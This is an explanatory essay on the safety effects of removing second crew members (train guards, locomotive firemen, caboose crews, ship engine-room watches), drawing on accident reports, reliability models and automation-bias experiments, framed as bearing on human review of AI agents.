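# Removing the second person: evidence from trains, mines and ships, and what it implies for human review of AI agents

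## What a second person adds, and how a regulator can judge it

In many dangerous trades, a second person works beside the one doing the job. A guard rides on a train with the driver, and a look-out stands on the bridge with a ship's officer. More recently, human reviewers have begun to approve actions proposed by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves using other software. Part of the second person's work is redundant checking, which means checking something that another person or a device has already done or checked. Railways, mines and shipping companies have spent decades removing these people, mostly because it saved wages and a machine seemed able to take over. Unions, operators, regulators and accident investigators still disagree about how the removals affected safety. Companies that run AI agents now face the same decision with far less experience to go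 on.

On many British trains, for example, a guard (also called a conductor) closes the doors, looks along the platform to see that nobody is caught in them, and signals to the driver, who starts the train. Under RSSB's *Station duties and train dispatch* (2007), a part of the British railway Rule Book that has since been replaced, guards, drivers and platform staff all had to check that the doors had closed properly and trapped nobody.

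At Bushey station, near London, on 26 March 2018, a passenger put her forearm between closing train doors, expecting them to reopen. They locked on it. The conductor, about 75 metres away, saw her close to the train but believed she was not touching it. A lamp in his cab showed that the door system had detected every door as closed. He took this to mean that nothing was caught, and signalled to the driver. The train dragged her about 27 metres, at up to 9 mph, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Passenger trapped in train doors and dragged at Bushey station* (2018). The conductor then heard her shouting, signalled the driver to stop and applied the emergency brake. She had a minor injury.

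The same electrical circuit lights the conductor's lamp and the lamp in the driver's cab, so the driver learns nothing from the second lamp that the first has not already shown.

The conductor failed at one task that evening and succeeded at another, and arguments about second persons go wrong when they run such tasks together. A second person may do four things:

- catch errors, as the conductor should have done when he looked along the train;
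- share the workload, so that the driver can attend to signals while somebody else deals with passengers;
- respond in an emergency, as the conductor did with the brake;
- notice what no procedure covers, such as an odd smell or a passenger who seems unwell.

A camera or a sensor may do the first of these better than a person while leaving nobody to do the other three. Some of the four are also easier to measure than others. An experimenter can plant errors and count how many are caught, and can time a driver with and without help. Emergencies are too rare to measure this way, and nobody can write a test for events that nobody has listed.

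A second person can also introduce errors. At Paisley Gilmour Street in Scotland in 1979, a guard gave the driver two bells, the signal to leave, and the driver set off without checking the signal ahead, which was red. The collision killed both drivers and five passengers. Railway staff called the habit "dingding and away", according to RSSB, and the rules afterwards allowed guards to give the bells only once the signal had cleared. Forty years later a guard at Park Road in Australia made the same mistake, and the train ran 305 metres past the point where it should have stopped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) credited two other people with averting a collision: a tutor riding in the cab of the other train and a network controller who sent an emergency stop. Any fair count of what a second person adds has to include both the errors they introduce and the accidents they help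 prevent.

### Two checks in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a guard misses 1 in 100 trapped passengers and a driver who looks afterwards misses 1 in 10. The two checks are independent if the driver is no more likely to miss a passenger whom the guard missed than any other. In that case the two rates multiply, and both checkers miss 1 passenger in 1,000 (1/100 × 1/10).

Nuclear engineers found early on that multiplying human error rates in this way gave implausibly low combined rates. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) provided a correction. The analyst starts with *p*, a person's ordinary chance of missing something, and judges how closely the second check depends on the first. The analyst then uses a number larger than *p* for the chance that the second checker misses what the first checker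 missed.

| Dependence | Driver's miss rate after the guard has missed | With *p* = 0.1 | Trapped passengers who get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 14.5% | about 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 23% | about 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 55% | about 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence the pair lets through more than five times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. Training the driver hardly helps, because even a driver with a *p* of zero would miss half of what the guard missed. The fractions are expert judgement, so the 55% is not a measured rate for railways. Even so, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still has analysts treat dependence as a separate step after they estimate each error rate.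 The NRC has since developed a model in which analysts work out how one person's failure changes the situation the next person faces.

A decision to remove a checker should take into account the marginal catch rate, which is the share of cases in which the checker stops an error that every other safeguard would have let through. Of 100,000 trapped passengers, the guard in the example misses 1,000. An independent driver saves 900 of these and a highly dependent one 450, so the driver's marginal catch rate is 0.9% or 0.45%. Tested alone, the same driver would score 90%. A log of everything a checker has caught is therefore poor evidence for keeping the post, since others might have caught most of it. If each miss can kill, a low marginal rate is also a poor reason to abolish the post.

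### Why checkers fail together

Shared information is the most obvious cause of two people failing together, as with the two lamps on one circuit. Engineers call a fault that disables all the backups at once a common-mode error. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines to the same cloud of volcanic ash.

Unlike backup machines, people know when a colleague will also check, and may check less carefully as a result. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this social shirking. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* in 2004, when American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. He warned that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact", in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. In *With safety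 and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman suspected social shirking in the loss of NASA's Genesis probe. The probe crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside-down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Sagan also worried about overcompensation, in which people who trust a backup take bigger risks. If that is right, removing a second person could make the remaining one more careful, which is about the best argument for removal that the theory offers.

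This argument has limits. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, agreed that independent failures are rare but held that a backup generally still lowers the chance of failure. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, pointed out that Sagan's reasoning shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Whether a given second check is worth having still has to be measured.

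One pair of experiments does measure something close to it. The experiments concern automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two forms of it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or against other evidence.

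Skitka had 80 students fly a simple simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce 6 events out of 100. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of those six on average, or 3%. Students with it missed 2.44, or 41%, although they knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not. If the students' misses had been independent of the aid's, those with the aid would also have missed about 3%. The handbook's formulas, with *p* at 3%, give 17% for moderate dependence and 52% for high, so the observed 41% is closer to high dependence. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100 against 84, and did worse only on the events the aid missed, which are the ones a human check is meant to catch.

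Skitka's second experiment tested whether a colleague would help. It used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other also had to watch for events while working through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. This time the aid stayed silent about six events and gave six wrong instructions. Across all crews, the students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six, and crew size made no significant difference to either. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference either, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining automation bias to them in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors.

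The participants were students with a few minutes' practice, while pilots have better training and more at stake. A non-significant difference among 96 crews also does not prove that the second person added nothing. Even so, the result counts against the simple argument that a second person helps because two pairs of eyes are better than one.

### Four kinds of evidence

A regulator who must approve the removal of a second person can start with the accident record, but it usually contains few cases. When RAIB published *Report 12/2016* (2016), on a passenger dragged by a train at Hayes & Harlington, it had investigated eight main-line accidents in ten years in which the dispatch of the train was a factor. Platform staff had dispatched two of the trains, guards two and drivers four. The difference between guards and drivers is weak evidence that guards are safer. If both were equally safe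 and had dispatched equal numbers of trains, six accidents would still split at least that unevenly about two times in three. They may not have dispatched equal numbers, and a regulator can't calculate accident rates without knowing the number of departures under each method. New cases are also accumulating slowly, with one such dragging accident in RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025*.

An operator can instead submit a risk assessment, which lists what might go wrong and estimates how often and how badly, or a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both can cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but they are only as good as their list of hazards. In 2013 a train at Newcastle Central dragged a passenger by the wrist after the conductor skipped the safety check. RAIB's *Report 19/2014* (2014) found that the people who designed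 and approved the train had known in 2004 that its doors could lock on a wrist. Nobody formally assessed the risk until 2010, when the operator did so after reports of trapped passengers and rated it tolerable.

A trial compares the old arrangement with the new one directly. It can count events that are more common than accidents, such as near misses or, as in Skitka's simulator, planted errors. The strictest version, the non-inferiority trial, tests whether the new arrangement is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The weakness of trials is that participants may behave unusually well.

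The remaining option is to inspect whatever will replace the person. After the accident at Bushey, the maintainer closed the train's doors on an object of the standard size, and they reopened as designed. But when RAIB tested a similar door, it registered as closed and locked with a man's wrist inside. An inspector therefore has to test for the hazard itself as well as against the specification, and has to repeat the inspection later. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2026) describes three incidents in north London in June 2022 in which trains dragged people. On one of the trains, the camera that should have shown the driver the doors was misaligned. One driver did not know that the door system could fail to detect a trapped hand, although the company had sent all its drivers a briefing about this.

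### Equivalence and the burden of proof

In these disputes, the evidence often has to meet an equivalence standard, which requires the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The two sides can still disagree about what to compare. Unions tend to want equivalence for each function, so that adding a door camera does not justify removing the person who could evacuate the train. Operators prefer to compare total harm, since a new train-protection system might save more lives than the guard did. Both positions are reasonable, but requiring equivalence for every function can keep an old arrangement in place indefinitely, and comparing totals can hide a loss that falls on a few people, such as disabled passengers.

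Whoever carries the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and it usually is because these accidents are so rare. If a rule requires a second person, an operator who wants an exemption normally carries the burden. If there is no rule, the operator can remove the second person, and a regulator or union that wants the post back must show that its absence does harm. One country can therefore keep the second person while another removes them on the same evidence.

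### The rule of three

Operators often answer that they have run for some time without the second person and have had no accidents. The rule of three, from statistics, shows how strong that evidence is. If the true accident rate is *r* per case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*nr*). Setting that chance at 5% gives *nr* ≈ 3, so after *n* cases without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 cases, this excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the old arrangement had one accident in 100,000 cases, the new one could have a rate nearly a hundred times higher and still fit the record. With one accident in *n* cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. These bounds assume that future cases will resemble past ones and that any accident would have been recorded.

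If the doors in the example of the guard and the driver catch somebody at 1 departure in 1,000, a train drags a passenger about once in a million departures when the two checks are independent, and about once in 180,000 when they are highly dependent. An operator needs about 545,000 departures without an accident to rule out the worse rate, and 3 million to rule out the better one. A metro might run that many in a few years, but a rural line never will. To get an answer sooner, an operator has to count something more common than accidents and show that it rises and falls with them.

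## Locomotive firemen, cabooses and engine-room watches, 1937–1997

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, a fireman fed the furnace while an engineer (the American term for a train driver) ran the train. Diesels have no furnace, and when the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad bought some in the 1930s, it put an engineer but no fireman in each. It replaced the second person with a dead-man's control, which stopped the train if the engineer let go of the throttle, according to Time magazine. The firemen's union wanted its members on diesels too, and in 1937 the railroads agreed to keep a fireman on most of them. The unions later asked for another crew member to mind the engine rooms of large diesels, but government boards refused in 1943 and 1949.

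The unions said that a fireman on a diesel kept a look-out, relayed signals, inspected the train, made small repairs on the move and took over if the engineer fell ill. The railroads called the job featherbedding (pay for unnecessary work) and said others on the train could do all of this. In November 1959 they proposed changing the work rules for firemen, along with many others. The dispute covered almost 200,000 employees of 195 companies, according to Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), one of the temporary panels that US presidents appoint to investigate rail disputes.

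A Presidential Railroad Commission of 15 members studied the question from 1960 to 1962. Its railroad and union members quarrelled so much that the five outsiders wrote nearly all of the report, according to Time's *Railroads*. They recommended gradually abolishing more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight trains and in the yards where railroads assemble trains, but keeping firemen on fast passenger trains, where the engineer was otherwise alone in the cab. On freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab too, so a fireman added less as a lookout.

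The unions refused these terms. To prevent a national strike, Congress imposed binding arbitration in 1963, which Time described as a first in peacetime. Arbitration Board 282 issued its award that November, with both union members dissenting (The Harvard Crimson, 1963).

The board's neutral members reviewed each of the fireman's tasks and rejected as irresponsible the charge that firemen did no useful work. But they found that the great majority of trains did not need a fireman as look-out, and that others could handle the mechanical duties. This was a qualitative argument about the marginal catch rate, because nobody had the numbers. The members found a continuing need only for the emergency task. A yard engine needed someone who could take over from an incapacitated engineer, unless it had a working dead-man's control. The award therefore required the control before a railroad could remove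 the fireman from a yard engine, as the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) confirms.

That condition was useful only if the control worked. Nine years after the award, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Factors Survey of Locomotive Cabs* (1972) found that the dead-man pedal did not satisfactorily check whether an engineer was alert. An engineer who dozes off can hold a pedal down with the weight of a leg.

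The award also let the union choose 10% of freight and yard crews to keep their firemen, on grounds of safety or workload. This made good use of crews' knowledge of particular runs, but it also spoiled a possible natural experiment. If the union picked the most dangerous runs, trains with firemen could have had more accidents than trains without them, even if the firemen were preventing some.

### Arkansas and the accident figures

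Arkansas had laws from 1907 and 1913 that still required firemen. On any railroad with more than 50 miles of line, for instance, a freight train of more than 25 cars had to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the federal award did not override such state laws. The railroads then argued that the laws placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, because they no longer made trains safer. A trial court agreed, finding that the extra crew had "no substantial effect on safety of operations" and that any small gain was not worth the cost.

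The evidence behind this finding was poor on both sides. Railroad employees described times when a fireman's lookout had helped avert a serious accident, but the engineer or brakeman might have seen the danger anyway. Nationally, accidents rose between 1964 and 1966, while the railroads were cutting crews. The trial court said that accidents had also been rising before the award, and that blaming crew size would be "pure speculation". The earlier rise weakens the union's case but does not rule out an additional effect from the cuts. Finding one would have required comparing the rise before and after the award, or comparing railroads that cut many firemen with railroads that cut few.

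The cost figures were little better. The railroads put the cost of compliance at $7.6 million a year in wages. They admitted the true figure was lower because engineers who worked without a fireman received extra pay, but they did not estimate how much lower.

In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the trial court should not have weighed inconclusive evidence against the judgment of a legislature or put a dollar value on the added safety. The Court did not find that firemen made trains safer. It noted that Arkansas voters had decisively rejected repeal of the laws in 1958, and it quoted Board 282's admission that safety is "essentially a relative concept" once a system meets adequate minimum standards. So the railroads could remove most firemen under the national award but still had to carry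 them through Arkansas. They complained that their trains had to slow down or stop at the state line to pick up the extra crew and let them off.

By 1970 the burden of proof had moved to the union. The award had eliminated 18,000 jobs, and the railroads said they had saved more than a billion dollars in six years. The union, which wanted many of the jobs back, took its case to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970). It presented an econometric analysis linking higher accident rates to the loss of firemen, and medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without one. It also reported a shortage of engineers, because railroads had trained and promoted firemen to become engineers, a function of the job that nobody would have seen by watching a fireman on a single trip.

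The railroads answered that the changes in the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. They calculated that restoring the 18,000 jobs would have raised the annual cost of firemen to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969. The board found the union's evidence "not sufficiently compelling" to overturn the earlier findings. It did not explain what was wrong with the econometrics, so the report leaves unclear whether firemen had been preventing accidents. The board's remedy was to phase out the job as its holders left and create a new post that combined the work of fireman and brakeman.

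### The caboose

The caboose was a car at the back of a freight train where part of the crew rode. They watched the cars ahead for trouble, such as an overheated wheel bearing or a part dragging on the track, and could apply the emergency brakes from the rear.

A freight train's brakes depend on a pipe of compressed air that runs the length of the train. To brake, the engineer lets air out at the front. The drop in pressure travels back along the pipe, and a valve on each car applies that car's brakes. A burst hose also lets air out, so the train stops. But if something blocks the pipe, the drop in pressure cannot get past it, and the cars behind the blockage don't brake. Somebody at the rear can then brake those cars by letting air out from that end.

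In the 1980s railroads began replacing the caboose with an end-of-train device, a radio unit attached to the last car. The first American devices sent a reading of the air pressure at the rear to a display in the locomotive but could not apply the brakes. In 1986 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national safety regulator, wrote these one-way devices into its rules. It decided against requiring two-way devices, which would let the engineer brake from the rear by radio. The agency later recalled its reasons in *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices* (1997): nobody was selling two-way devices at the time, they would have cost much more, and the agency saw no demonstrated need for them.

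Removing the caboose also had a safety benefit. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation R-87-17 and -18* (1987) pointed out that a rear-end collision could no longer hurt anyone riding in a caboose.

Canada asked for much more evidence. In September 1985 the Canadian Transport Commission ordered the railways to test the devices' reliability and to record what caboose crews did, so that it could analyse how much the crews' work contributed to safety. The railways ran the tests from November 1985 to June 1986 over about 700,000 km of track, in varied climates and terrain, according to a letter from CP Rail (1986). CP Rail was confident that the results would support removing cabooses. The union had opposed even the tests, arguing that trains without cabooses were unsafe and that the tests would prove nothing.

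Hearings followed, with 232 witnesses over 54 days. On 14 December 1987 the commission's railway committee allowed the railways to drop the caboose and move its crew to the locomotive. It judged that this would add no overall risk, provided that they met 37 conditions. OKthePK.ca's *Cabooseless Trains Permitted by RTC* (1988), a reprint from CP Rail's newspaper, describes several of them:

- The engineer must be able to apply the emergency brakes from the rear.
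- A train may not run more than 96.5 km without passing a working detector for hot bearings and dragging equipment, or an inspection by an employee.
- A train may not leave a crew-change point unless every part of the end-of-train system works.
- If a part fails on the way, the train must go no faster than 40 km/h to the next crew-change point.
- Every report of an accident must state whether the train had a caboose.

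Canada therefore required rear braking from the start, a decade before the United States did. Its conditions also covered each function separately, included a fallback for equipment failure and provided for collecting data afterwards. The argument about the back of the train continued, and in *Rail transportation safety recommendation R96-12* (1996) the Transportation Safety Board of Canada asked the government to reassess the risk of running trains without cabooses or lights at the rear. Another train might run into the unlit end of such a train, where there could be tank cars of dangerous goods.

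### Helena and Cajon Pass

In the early hours of 2 February 1989, at −27°F (−33°C), a 49-car train without a caboose stopped on a mountain grade above Helena, Montana. The leading locomotive had lost power and heat, and its engineer decided to rearrange the locomotives. The crew uncoupled them and left the cars held only by their air brakes. The rules required hand brakes on 27 cars, but the crew set none. The air brakes leaked in the cold and released. The cars rolled back to Helena and hit a standing locomotive, and chemicals on board caught fire and exploded. About 3,500 people had to leave their homes, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision and Derailment of Montana Rail Link Freight Train with Locomotive Units* (1989).

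Five crew members were present, including two engineers who both believed they were in charge. One of the engineers disagreed with the plan to rearrange the locomotives but did not say so. He also had a display showing the pressure at the rear of the train, which should have dropped when the other engineer applied the brakes but stayed at 75 pounds per square inch. He assumed that the device had frozen or stopped transmitting and took no further action.

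With a two-way device, he could have checked the radio link and tried to apply the brakes from the rear. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended such devices for every train without a caboose. It conceded that one would probably not have stopped this train once it was moving. The FRA later doubted that the device would have prevented the accident, because the air had already been leaking away.

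Helena is better evidence for keeping somebody with the cars. The crew took about 15 minutes to report the runaway, which left the dispatcher no time to warn the city. The railroad accepted that a crew member with the cars would probably have raised the alarm in time, but it did not say how that person could have stopped the cars.

A collision at Cajon Pass in California on 14 December 1994 made the case for rear braking much stronger. A freight train descending the pass ran into the back of a stationary coal train. A blockage in the moving train's air pipe, between the third and fourth cars, had left almost the whole train without brakes. Two crew members jumped before the collision and were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation R-95-44* (1995) concluded that a two-way device would have prevented the accident, and urged the FRA to stop delaying a rule.

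Another train ran away down the same pass on 1 February 1996, and this one did have a two-way device. Before departure the engineer tried to arm it, which would have linked the unit in the cab to the one at the rear, but he got an error message. He told the mechanic at the back of the train, who replied "Okay", and neither mentioned it again. The train left without a working link. On the descent the engineer found that his brakes had almost no effect. Thirteen minutes after leaving the summit, the train derailed on a curve at an estimated 70 mph or more, killing the conductor and the brakeman and seriously injuring the engineer.

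The National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Freight Train H-BALT1-31* (1996) attributed the accident to a blockage that investigators never identified and to the lack of rules ensuring that railroads used two-way devices consistently. Under the Canadian conditions, a train with that error message could not have left the yard. After the accident, the railroad adopted a similar rule for the pass and gave crews hands-on training with the device.

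All three crew members had been riding at the front. The conductor and the brakeman would count as second and third persons under a crew-size rule, but from the front they could not release the air behind the blockage.

A caboose crew might or might not have done so. At Granite, Wyoming, in 1979, a closed valve cut off the air behind the sixth car of a train that did have a caboose. The crew at the rear could have applied the emergency brakes when the train went too fast, but they did not, and it derailed. The NTSB concluded that braking from the caboose would have stopped the train. Assuming that every caboose crew would have responded perfectly in an emergency therefore overstates what the railroads gave up.

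### The rule of 1997

In 1992 Congress ordered the FRA to require two-way devices and gave it until the end of 1993 to write the rule. The agency published the rule in January 1997, and it took effect that July. The law exempted trains with crewed cabooses, as well as most trains that kept to 30 mph or less and avoided steep grades.

To estimate the benefits, the FRA listed 16 accidents between March 1991 and February 1996 that two-way devices might have prevented. The accidents killed 4 people and injured 65. The agency's experts estimated a 90% chance that a device would have prevented the accident in twelve cases and a 50% chance in the other four, which adds up to about 13 accidents prevented. These percentages are rough marginal catch rates, estimated by people who already knew how each accident had happened.

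| FRA estimate over 20 years | Present value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the rule | $264 million |
| Benefit from preventing similar accidents | $92 million |
| Net cost | $172 million |

On these figures the rule cost almost three times what it saved, but the FRA adopted it anyway. It argued that past accidents understated the danger, because the next runaway might release toxic chemicals in a city, and that it would be irresponsible to wait for enough disasters to justify the cost. This argument is reasonable, but it would have applied equally in 1986, when the agency wanted a demonstrated need first. The main changes since then were that manufacturers had begun selling the device and that people had died.

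The early record was misleading. When Congress held hearings in 1991, supporters of the two-way device struggled to name accidents that it would have prevented, and the FRA later described the first years without cabooses as "relatively favorable". The agency's list for the following five years averages about three preventable accidents a year, a rate that would have produced about 15 in the five years before the hearings. Perhaps far fewer trains ran without cabooses at first, or perhaps investigators did not ask whether a brake at the rear would have helped. A requirement like Canada's to record whether each train had a caboose would have made the question easier to answer, especially alongside counts of the miles trains ran with and without one.

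### Engine rooms at sea

Ships' engineers traditionally stood watch in the engine room day and night, reading gauges, adjusting the machinery and dealing with faults. In the late 1960s shipowners began to install automatic controls that could do much of this work. The engineers could then work elsewhere during the day and sleep at night. Regulators call an engine room run this way a periodically unattended machinery space.

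The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety, requires this arrangement to be as safe as a staffed engine room. Alarms must reach the engineers' cabins and common rooms, and also the bridge if the officer there needs to act. If nobody responds within a set time, a further alarm calls the engineers. A fault that poses an immediate danger must shut down the affected machinery automatically. The main engine, however, may shut itself down only to prevent something like serious damage or an explosion, because losing propulsion near rocks or in traffic is also dangerous. The ship must carry documents showing that it is fit to operate this way, and must undergo regular inspections and tests.

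This change was less drastic than the other two. Equipment took over monitoring the engine room, but engineers were still aboard to respond, and they could go back to standing watches if the alarms proved unreliable. A railroad that had scrapped its cabooses could not reverse the change as easily.

Unattended engine rooms were one of several changes that allowed smaller crews. A typical American ship carried about 45 people around 1960, while a new one in 1990 carried 20 to 24, and some highly automated foreign ships carried 8 to 12. The US Coast Guard asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, whether smaller crews were dangerous. The council's two-year study found no causal link between crew size and safety, according to MarineLink's *Study Finds No Causal Link Between Crew Size And Maritime Safety*. Over the previous 20 years, accidents to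 ships and injuries to crews had fallen substantially.

Ships and their equipment also changed over those 20 years, so the fall in accidents does not show that smaller crews were harmless. Likewise, the rise in railroad accidents after 1963 does not show that firemen had been essential. In both industries many things changed at once, and national totals could not separate their effects.

Some harms from a smaller crew would also take time to show up in the accident figures. The National Research Council's *Crew Size and Maritime Safety* (1990) includes comments from critics who said that reduced crews postponed or neglected maintenance. Some owners sent temporary gangs aboard to catch up, and one critic complained that the gangs left a mess in the engine room for the crew to clean up. A neglected pump may run for years before it fails, and by then few people will connect the failure with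 the smaller crew.

The Council did not recommend keeping the old rules. It explained that American law still reflected the age of steamships. The law divided most of the crew into three watches, although most people on a modern ship no longer stood watch, and it barred deck and engine staff from helping in each other's departments. It did not effectively limit anyone's working hours, so a fully staffed ship could comply even if its crew was exhausted.

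The Council instead proposed calculating the crew each ship needed from the work to be done, using a model that its researchers had tested on real ships. The Coast Guard would conditionally approve a smaller crew and then order sea trials, during which logs of crew activities would test the model's predictions. Such a trial can show within weeks whether the remaining crew have enough time to work and sleep. It is harder to learn from logs of ordinary days whether they would cope with a fire or a flooded engine room.

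## British passenger trains without guards, 1982–2026

British Rail began running passenger trains without guards in 1982, on the line between Bedford and London St Pancras, according to a RAIL magazine article cited in Full Fact's *Rail dispute* (2016). American railroads were giving up the caboose at the time. The line's new electric trains had power-operated doors that the driver could close from the cab. Mirrors or television monitors on the platforms let the driver see along the side of the train, and the driver could talk to the signaller by cab radio. Each piece of equipment replaced part of the guard's job. Before radio, for instance, the guard of a stranded train had to walk back along the line to protect it from the next train.

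Under driver-only operation (DOO), the driver alone is responsible for the train's safe movement and its doors. A broader British term, driver-controlled operation (DCO), covers every train whose driver works the doors, including trains with other staff aboard.

British law does not require a guard, so the method spread one route at a time. By 2016 it covered about 30% of services, according to the RMT, the union that represents most guards. That year Southern, which runs trains between London and the south coast, set out to extend it to longer routes. Its conductors would become on-board supervisors, who would look after passengers while the driver operated the doors.

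Southern argued in *Independent rail safety body concludes “no increased risk” from driver-only-operation* that the change could even make trains safer, because a driver working alone cannot misunderstand a conductor's signal. Such a misunderstanding had killed seven people at Paisley Gilmour Street. A train could also run when its second crew member failed to turn up. Huw Merriman MP pointed out to union leaders that cancelling such trains causes dangerous overcrowding at stations. The RMT and Aslef, the drivers' union, responded by striking.

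### From "safe" to "safe if"

Ministers told the public that independent inspectors had found driver-only operation (DOO) safe. They relied partly on the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a research and standards body owned by the rail industry. The RSSB had said in June 2016 that none of its research showed any increased risk from "properly implemented" DOO.

MPs on the Transport Committee examined that claim on 28 November 2016 (*Oral evidence*, 2016). George Bearfield, the RSSB's director of system safety, first agreed that DOO was safe. The committee's chair, Louise Ellman, pressed him on the conditions, and after a dozen questions he agreed that it was safe provided that somebody had assessed the risks at each location. Ellman also said that RSSB research from March 2015 had found DOO merely "safety neutral", and only with a range of precautions. Bearfield did not think that the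 more confident statement of 2016 was based on any new research.

Because of the word "if", the answer depends on a great many local assessments rather than on the method itself. The train companies make these assessments themselves, and the regulator checks them. The industry replied, fairly, that a train with a guard also needs good lighting, a clear view and trained staff, and that its operator must assess the same risks. But when Ellman asked how often an emergency required a second safety-trained person, none of the witnesses had a figure, and without one nobody could have worked out the guard's marginal catch rate in emergencies.

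### The inspection of Southern

Five weeks later, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the British rail regulator, published its inspection report on Southern, *GTR* (2017), named after Southern's parent company, Govia Thameslink Railway. The inspectors read the company's risk assessments and test results and then rode on its trains.

Southern had run test trains after dark to survey the lighting at every station on the new routes. The minimum is 20 lux along the whole platform, about as bright as a well-lit street. Some stations fell short, and Southern promised not to use the new method there until it had improved the lights or found another way of dispatching trains, such as platform staff.

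Southern also used the night trains to test whether a driver could see people, including small children, on the strip of platform beside the full length of the train. Where the driver could not, workers improved the lighting, cut back foliage or made other changes, and Southern tested again. By day, extra staff got on and off ordinary trains at the doors that were hardest to watch. Southern arranged for more platform staff at stations where crowds would block the driver's view at certain times.

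Southern had also tried leaving the monitors in the cab switched on until the train reached about 4 mph, as London Overground had done since about 2014. ORR saw a clear advantage over the old method, since a conductor can watch the platform from a moving train only from a driving cab. The benefit is brief, because a train that accelerates at half a metre per second squared reaches 4 mph in under four seconds, after about 3 metres. A driver watching the monitors might also pass a red signal. Southern assessed that risk and concluded that watching could still make departures safer.

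An inspector then travelled with a driver, by day and by night, between Horsham and Bognor Regis, where the new method was already in use. The quality of the camera images varied, but the inspector judged all of them adequate, and the driver never had to leave the cab to check the train. ORR told Southern to clean the camera lenses more often and criticised how the company had planned the change and notified staff. Overall, it found that the method met legal requirements, given suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff.

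Aslef's general secretary, Mick Whelan, replied in City A.M.'s *Southern rail driver-operated doors* that ORR had said only that the method could be safe, and that some of the improvements ORR recommended were not yet in place. The RMT complained that ORR had taken no evidence from unions and had looked only at the doors. The first complaint seems too strong, since ORR had considered union representatives' concerns about the cameras and met Aslef's representatives that week. The second is better supported, because ORR's published findings do not cover fires, evacuations or help for disabled passengers.

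Drivers may also fail to notice what a camera shows. Southern's tests with small children established only that the children would appear on the screen. Whelan had told the MPs that drivers on long trains might face 24 images and have about two seconds to look at them. He also cited RSSB research from March 2015 in which, he said, drivers with 12 images would pick up a safety incident only 90% of the time. The decision needed figures like this, but this one settles little without the equivalent figure for guards.

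In April 2017 the regulator followed up with six principles, in ORR's *Railway Safety Principles on Driver Controlled Operation* (2017):

- Trains should suit the platforms they serve, with good cameras and doors that detect trapped objects.
- Platforms should suit the trains, in matters such as lighting, curvature and the gap at the edge.
- The method of operation should suit the passengers, the crowding and the staff available at each station.
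- Staff should be competent before the change, and should know the limits of the equipment, including that doors can trap small objects.
- Companies should plan the change, involve union safety representatives in designing the tests, and keep a log of unresolved problems.
- Companies should manage the system throughout its life, learn from incidents, and adopt improvements where the benefits justify them.

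Companies must "have regard to" these principles, and inspectors may refer to them when enforcing the law. The principles do not set a minimum standard of performance, such as the share of trapped passengers that a driver must detect, or require companies to match each of the guard's functions. Assistance in an emergency is the last of the twelve factors listed under the first principle.

### Injury rates under drivers and conductors

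The RSSB measures harm in fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI), which counts each injury as a fraction of a death. According to Railway Technology, it reported 0.87 FWI per billion passenger journeys for 2010 to 2015 when drivers dispatched the train and 1.35 when conductors did. The rate was about a third lower with drivers, which on its face suggests that they dispatched trains more safely.

Both rates are very low. Bearfield (2017), in *Rail risk*, estimated a regular commuter's annual risk of being killed during train dispatch at about 1 in 6.7 million, compared with 1 in 400,000 from all causes on the railway. Even if the unions were right about which method was more dangerous, the difference would hardly matter to any one passenger.

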